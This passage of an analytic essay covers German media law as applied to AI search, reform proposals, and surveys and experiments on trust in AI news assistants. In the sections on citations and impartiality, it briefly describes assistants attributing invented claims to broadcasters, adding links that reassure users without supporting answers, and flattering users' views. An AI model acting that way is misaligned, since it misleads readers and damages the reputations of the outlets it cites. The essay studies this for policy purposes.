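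A separate duty of prominence requires user interfaces, such as the menu on a smart television, to make certain "public-value" content easy to find. This includes content from public broadcasters and from private services that the regulators select for their contribution to diversity. Compliance is simple to check on a menu, because a viewer can see whether the broadcaster's button is there.

Germany also differs from the American cases in who judges compliance. President Trump's agencies apply his order, whereas German media authorities must by law be independent of the government. One of them, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), asked for that principle of distance from the state to cover intermediaries too. It also asked for the power to investigate intermediaries and require them to help establish the facts, which suggests that the non-discrimination rule has been hard to enforce.

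### Whether the treaty reaches AI assistants

In July 2026, the ZAK, a commission of Germany's 14 media authorities, decided that parts of the country's media treaty apply to Google's AI Overviews and to Perplexity. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* describes the decisions as the first to apply the treaty to AI search. Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* links them to an earlier court ruling against Google over false statements.

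The regulators put the services in two categories. They regard the answer as the company's own content, as the Munich court did, so the company can't rely on the protection that European law gives to those who only pass on what others publish. A legal opinion for Die Medienanstalten, the media authorities' joint organisation, considers tests such as whether a company has editorial control over other people's material or plays an "active role" in presenting it. The services also influence which publishers people find, because they attach links to their answers. Unternehmen-Heute's *Medienaufsicht*, a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the ZAK as concluding that this makes them intermediaries with duties to protect diversity. The ZAK also complained that Google's prominent summaries make the ordinary list of links harder to find.

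This double classification makes sense because Gemini both writes answers and selects sources. An answer stating that astronauts were never stuck in space is Gemini's own content, which calls for a duty of accuracy. Choosing which three newspapers to cite is what a search engine does, and it calls for a duty to select links fairly.

The decisions name only Google's summaries and Perplexity, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026), the reasoning about Perplexity covers its chatbot as well as its news feature. The ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said that regulators would now apply media law consistently to AI search engines and chatbots, which could include ChatGPT and Claude.

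Appeals by the companies could stop them, and so could European law, which generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the country where it is based. For Google, that is Ireland. Individual countries can make only narrow exceptions, according to a summary of the rules by Die Medienanstalten. In October 2025, a case was pending at the EU's top court on whether Germany can enforce the treaty's transparency rule against intermediaries based abroad.

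The prominence duty does not clearly apply to assistants. The treaty's text, published in Saxony's legal database REVOSax, places the findability rules in the part on media platforms and user interfaces and covers intermediaries in a separate part. An assistant that answers in prose does not present a menu of channels, as such interfaces do.

### Proposals to go further

In October 2025 the states agreed to pursue a reform meant to close some of these gaps (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*). The discussion paper behind it, the Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), suggests that AI services might have to name and link their sources, check answers for plausibility against reliable ones, take responsibility for what they generate, and give publishers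 a contact. It also raises the possibility of minimum journalistic standards for AI that produces its own content. Such rules would legally require AI services to take on an editor's duties of sourcing, verification and accountability.

They are still proposals. A first reform treaty reached Berlin's parliament in August 2026, but the Senat von Berlin's explanation (2026) mentions AI tools that regulators themselves may use to supervise the media. In September, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states were planning a further treaty to regulate AI information services.

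Die Medienanstalten (2026) published recommendations that would bring back something like the Fairness Doctrine. Intermediaries might have to show minority and opposing views alongside those users already hold, and very large platforms would have to favour trusted sources such as public broadcasters. The rule on opposing views would need a test of due weight to avoid false balance. The list of trusted sources would need a process for removing sources as well as adding them, which the Rundfunkkommission's paper proposes for public-value status on television.

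Public broadcasters have been asking for this kind of recognition. At a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Its representative Luis Jiménez complained that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences, Advanced Television reported. But the EBU's formal request that day was for governments to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in their national AI rules. Among its partners, the children's rights group 5Rights wanted developers to prove that AI is safe and accurate before children use it, and Fondation Abeona wanted open standards that technology companies can't dictate alone.

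The EBU's request would benefit its own members, and by itself it would not oblige AI companies to correct their answers. There is still a reasonable case for it, because public broadcasters work under rules that most websites don't. But the right source depends on the question. A local paper may know more about a council's finances than the national broadcaster does, and a public broadcaster is a poor judge of a dispute over its own licence fee. In countries where the government controls the public broadcaster, a rule favouring it would spread propaganda.

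Prominence could also harm the broadcasters if it came without a duty of accuracy. In the EBU's test, Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to the broadcaster's work. A law that made assistants cite public broadcasters more often could lead them to attribute more invented claims to those broadcasters.

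## What audiences trust and whom they blame

An assistant that attributes an invented claim to a broadcaster does the most harm if people believe the claim, or if they blame the broadcaster once it proves false. Surveys and experiments show how people react in both cases. They also test whether readers rely on what editors give them, which is one of the reasons editors have duties.

### Who trusts chatbots

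The largest regular survey is the Digital News Report, published every June by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets answered the 2026 survey, according to the University of Oxford. Of these, 37 percent said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Institute began asking in 2015. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in most individual news brands has held up, so people seem to think worse of "the news" in general than of the outlets they know.

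Chatbots did worse still, with 20 percent of people trusting the news they provide. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the report, divides that figure by use. Among people who use chatbots, 44 percent trust them for news, compared with 17 percent of everyone else. One person in ten gets news from a chatbot each week, and the figures fit together if those people are the users in question:

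0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 20%.

The low average trust in chatbots therefore comes mostly from people who don't use them for news. Based on the same numbers, about 22 percent of people who trust chatbots use them for news, compared with about 7 percent of people who don't trust them.

The Institute takes the 44 percent as a sign that users think chatbots perform reasonably well. That may be right, but people who already trusted chatbots were also more likely to start using them, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Trust and use go together in Britain, where both are far below the global average. Press Gazette reported that only 6 percent of people there trust news from chatbots and 4 percent use them for it.

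### Why another survey found 72 percent

In the autumn the Institute published a second survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), for which the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72 percent of those who had used AI for news trusted it, 28 points more than in the Digital News Report.

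The gap is too large to be due to chance. About 9 percent of people in the six countries with earlier data used AI for news. If the other three countries were similar, the 72 percent is a share of roughly 1,600 people, with a random error of two or three percentage points.

The two surveys probably got different results mainly because they asked different questions. The Digital News Report asked about news from chatbots in general, while the autumn survey asked people about AI output for a purpose they had just said they used it for. Many people who distrust the news in general trust their own newspaper, and they may likewise distrust chatbots in general but trust the ones they use.

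The surveys also cover different countries, though this ought to narrow the gap. The Digital News Report includes India, Brazil and Kenya as well as Europe and North America. The autumn survey covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British are unusually suspicious of chatbots.

But people who get news from chatbots may trust them even in a country where most people are suspicious. Where only 4 percent of people get news this way, those few are likely to be enthusiasts. In South Korea, where 14 percent do, the group probably includes more people with doubts. The 72 percent may therefore partly reflect who the users were. Models also improved between the two surveys. Only asking the same people both questions could show how much each of these differences contributes.

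The higher figure is more relevant to the duty of verification because it concerns answers that people asked for and received. It suggests that most people who get their news from an assistant rely on it.

### Convenience and reliance

Simon reports that only 21 percent of users said they chose AI because they thought it more reliable than the alternatives, while 64 percent wanted faster and easier answers and 56 percent liked being able to have a conversation. An AI company could argue that its users want convenience and know they are not getting a newspaper, so it doesn't owe them the care a newspaper should take.

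The argument is mistaken because people's reasons for choosing a service can differ from what they need from it. Most people choose a pharmacy because it is nearby, but they still count on the pharmacist to give them the right pills. The Simon survey is consistent with this, since far more people trusted the answers than sought them out for their reliability.

People also ask chatbots to do work close to an editor's. Across 45 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 42 percent of those who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, 34 percent ask for summaries, and 33 percent ask whether a news source is reliable. Checking reliability ranks high among these uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free. Someone there who asks whether an exiled newspaper can be trusted probably has few other ways to find out, and the newspaper could lose a reader if the answer is careless.

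People are much less comfortable with AI inside newsrooms. Simon and colleagues found that 12 percent are comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19 percent with news made mostly by AI under human oversight, and 67 percent with news made by people. These figures are compatible with high trust among chatbot users, who are still a small minority. People may also hold newspapers to a standard they don't apply to chatbots.

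Older surveys seem to show the opposite. In the Digital News Report for 2016, 36 percent of people thought automatic selection based on their past reading was a good way to get news, and 30 percent said the same of selection by editors. In *My Friends, Editors, Algorithms, and I*, Thurman, Moeller and colleagues (2019) analysed those answers, which came from more than 53,000 people in 26 countries. By 2023 the figures had fallen to 30 and 27 percent. These surveys are now dated because they covered software that ranked journalists' stories but wrote none of its own. Even then, neither method had majority support.

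### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something people feel, while trustworthiness means deserving it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be for people to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't, rather than simply to trust more.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 20 contain a serious error, which is about the rate of significant accuracy problems the EBU found in 2025. Anna believes 70 of the answers without much thought, so she probably accepts 56 sound ones and 14 faulty ones. Ben checks dates and is wary of breaking news. He also believes 70 answers, but 68 of them are sound and 2 are faulty. A survey would record the same level of trust for both, though Anna believed seven times as many faulty answers.

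To get more users like Ben, a company would have to tell people when its assistant tends to fail, which might make them trust it less overall. Simon and colleagues tested people's understanding of AI with 52 true-or-false questions. Among people equally aware of AI tools, those who understood AI better trusted it slightly less, because they knew more about its limits. In a 2026 British survey, 37 percent of people did not realise that AI tools sometimes make up information or sources, which leaves them poorly placed to decide when to check an answer.

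### Borrowed credibility

That British figure comes from a survey of 1,000 people by the polling company Ipsos for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. The main result, reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), is that more than 90 percent of people who completely trusted the source cited in an AI answer also trusted the answer. That share fell to about 25 percent among people who neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and to about 10 percent among those who completely distrusted it.

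Reeves, who runs the AOP, concludes that AI companies gain credibility from news brands and should pay them for it. The publishers who commissioned the survey stand to benefit from that conclusion. The survey also shows only a correlation. People who trust institutions in general will tend to trust both the BBC and an answer that cites it. A better test would give everyone the same answer and randomly vary which outlet appeared beside it.

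AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) also overstates its finding that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking through if they trust the source more. In Reeves's own figures, 32 percent of those who completely trusted the source were willing to stop at the answer, compared with 35 percent of those who completely distrusted it. Almost half of those who trusted the source said they would click on at least one link, while hardly anyone who completely distrusted it said the same.

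Experiments give firmer evidence that citations increase trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people ask a chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but the researchers did not assign who checked, so people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

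Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found something similar outside the laboratory. In *Search Arena*, they analysed about 12,000 votes by people who had asked their own questions and compared two AI systems' answers. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that did not support the claim beside them.

These findings count against the idea that links make up for the lack of an editor. A link helps readers who open it, but it also reassures readers who don't, whether or not the page supports the answer. An AI company that trains its model to please users could therefore add links that reassure them without supporting the answer. So the duty of sourcing has to cover whether each cited page supports the claim.

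### What people say and what they click

In the Digital News Report, 4 percent of all respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 percent use chatbots for news, so that is a little over four in ten of those users. These figures are self-reported, and the Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds more responsible.

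Records of what people do look very different. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent. When the page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits.

In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who saw AI answers in search said they consistently clicked on the sources. If that third had clicked only half the time and nobody else had clicked at all, people would have clicked on a source in about 16 percent of visits.

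Exaggeration explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Pew counted every search, including trivial ones not worth checking, and studied only Americans, whereas the Institute surveyed people in six countries. People who say they "often" click may be thinking of the few questions that mattered to them. Still, a company can't assume that readers will catch its errors just because they say they check.

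Chatbot users who click on links are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. They are less likely to say they want more detail (51 percent, against 59 percent for search). Many of those who follow a chatbot's links are therefore doing the checking an editor would do, and broken or irrelevant links are a particular problem for them.

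### Who gets the blame

Readers who discover an error in a summary may not know who made it. The BBC studied this in 2025 and published its research alongside the EBU's test of assistants. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the research found that people of all ages held the cited source at least partly responsible for errors in AI summaries. Many also expected publishers and regulators to step in.

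Blaming the source for a faulty summary is unfair to a broadcaster whose story was accurate, but it is an understandable mistake. Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione appeared under the BBC's name, and nothing in it showed that the BBC had written something else. To assign the blame correctly, a reader would have to compare the summary with the original story. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 percent of its stories wrong and an assistant garbles another 10 percent when it summarises them. The assistant would then have caused about five in six of the faulty summaries, and a reader who split the blame equally would blame the newspaper far too much.

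Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK, concerns AI in the media more generally. It found that 63 percent look to government and independent regulators to govern the technology, but that people still hold media brands directly responsible. Holding a newspaper responsible is reasonable when it publishes AI summaries on its own website, because it decided to use the software, but not when another company summarises its work without asking.

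Both surveys recorded opinions about blame but didn't measure how many people stop reading an outlet after an assistant misquotes it. The BBC also has an interest in showing that assistants damage its reputation, although a finding that people blame the BBC doesn't flatter it.

If the blame does fall partly on publishers, AI companies have less reason to prevent errors. For example, better checking might cost a company $6 million a year and prevent $10 million in damage to reputations. The company would pay for the checking if it suffered all the damage. But if publishers suffered half, checking would save the company only $5 million, less than it cost. The company would still gain whatever trust the publishers' names brought to its answers. This is a stronger argument for a duty of accurate sourcing than the surveys of trust provide, because competition for users would not solve the problem.

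### When honesty costs trust

Editors have duties to be open about how they work and to admit mistakes. Experiments suggest that audiences sometimes punish them for it.

For *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans real news articles written by AI, either with or without a label saying so. The label lowered trust in the news organisation by about half a point on an 11-point scale, even though readers did not find the labelled articles less accurate or less fair. The drop occurred mostly among people who already trusted the news more and those who knew more about journalism. Yet over 80 percent of participants wanted news organisations to tell readers when they use AI. Listing an article's sources removed most of the drop in trust.

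*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People took the label to mean that AI had written the headline with no human supervision, so a label that described the editor's role might have had a smaller effect.

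Labeling a text as AI-written can change who people think wrote it without changing how much it persuades them. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people were persuaded. The study tested arguments rather than news reports, but it gives reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" label would protect readers from a misleading summary.

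*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) found that when news outlets retracted mistaken reports, people's beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. An outlet that cared only about its reputation might therefore prefer to say nothing, especially if few people had noticed the mistake. AI companies face the same temptation and can more easily stay silent, because often only one user has seen the error.

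The loss may be temporary. A newspaper that corrects itself for years may earn a better reputation than one that never does, if readers can compare it with others over that time, but a single experiment can't test this. Trusting an outlet slightly less may also be the right response to a serious error, because readers have learned something about its reliability.

These results count against using trust scores to judge whether a company is doing its duty. A company could raise its score by hiding its use of AI, skipping corrections and adding decorative links.

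### The demand for impartial news

In the Digital News Report for 2026, 45 percent of people said they prefer news without a particular point of view, and 22 percent said they prefer news that shares their own. The Reuters Institute (2026) says support for impartiality "persists" even though many people are dissatisfied with the news they get. Advanced Television notes that the shift towards social media and video has hardly affected this support.

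This is good evidence that a balanced assistant would suit more people than a partisan one. But 45 percent is less than half, and the minority who want sources that share their views is large enough to support its own newspapers, channels and perhaps assistants.

People's choices may also differ from what they say when asked. Milli and colleagues built a Twitter feed from users' own ratings, and it became one-sided, though this didn't require any user to reject impartiality.

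People also disagree about which news is impartial. In an experiment published in 1985, Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed the same American television reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. Each group thought the reports were biased against its side. Two users who both ask for news without a point of view may therefore want different answers, and an assistant that tried to satisfy each would end up flattering both users' views.

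Audiences also say they want independence. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026), an account of the Digital News Report by a network of investigative journalists, puts the share who see undue influence on the news from owners and from politicians at 70 percent. In January 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its advertising test, Ipsos asked 1,085 American adults about advertisements in AI search results, and 63 percent said they would trust the results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* (2026).

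OpenAI went ahead with advertising, and that business grew quickly. People may still have meant what they said, because they can keep using a service that they trust less, particularly if they came for convenience. A company that looks only at how many users it keeps will not see the loss of trust.

### Whether expectations create duties

In surveys, "expect" can mean either to predict that something will happen or to think that it should, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. People can predict that an assistant will make mistakes and still think it shouldn't, so a user who says "I expect it to be wrong sometimes" has not excused the company.

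The accuracy people predict from an AI system is a poor basis for its maker's duties, because the company could then reduce its obligations by leading people to expect less. The Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI came fairly close to rewarding this when it gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors.

People's views on what a company ought to do are a better guide, but they aren't decisive either. Many people hold the BBC partly responsible for summaries it did not write and cannot withdraw, but their opinion doesn't give the BBC a duty to prevent those summaries. Public demands can also conflict, as when people insist on labels and then think less of the outlets that use them.

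Expectations matter more when the company has created them. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport has a duty that a stranger doesn't, because the friend has planned around the promise. An AI company that advertises accurate, up-to-date answers, puts well-known newspapers' names beside them and writes in a confident tone has likewise invited people to rely on it, so it can't excuse itself with a line of small print. On this view, the 72 percent matters because the company encouraged the trust and profits from it. If people had come to trust a product that its maker plainly described as a toy, the maker would owe them much less.

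Expectations can also settle the details of a duty that exists for other reasons, as they do under Ofcom's impartiality rules. How much balance users can demand of an openly partisan assistant depends partly on what they expect from it, but nobody expects any assistant to invent quotations.

An argument from users' expectations also leaves out the people the answers describe, such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had no agreement with OpenAI about accuracy. Even if every user regarded an assistant's answers as gossip, someone could still lose a job or a contract over a false accusation. A company's duties to the people it describes can't depend on how much its users trust it.
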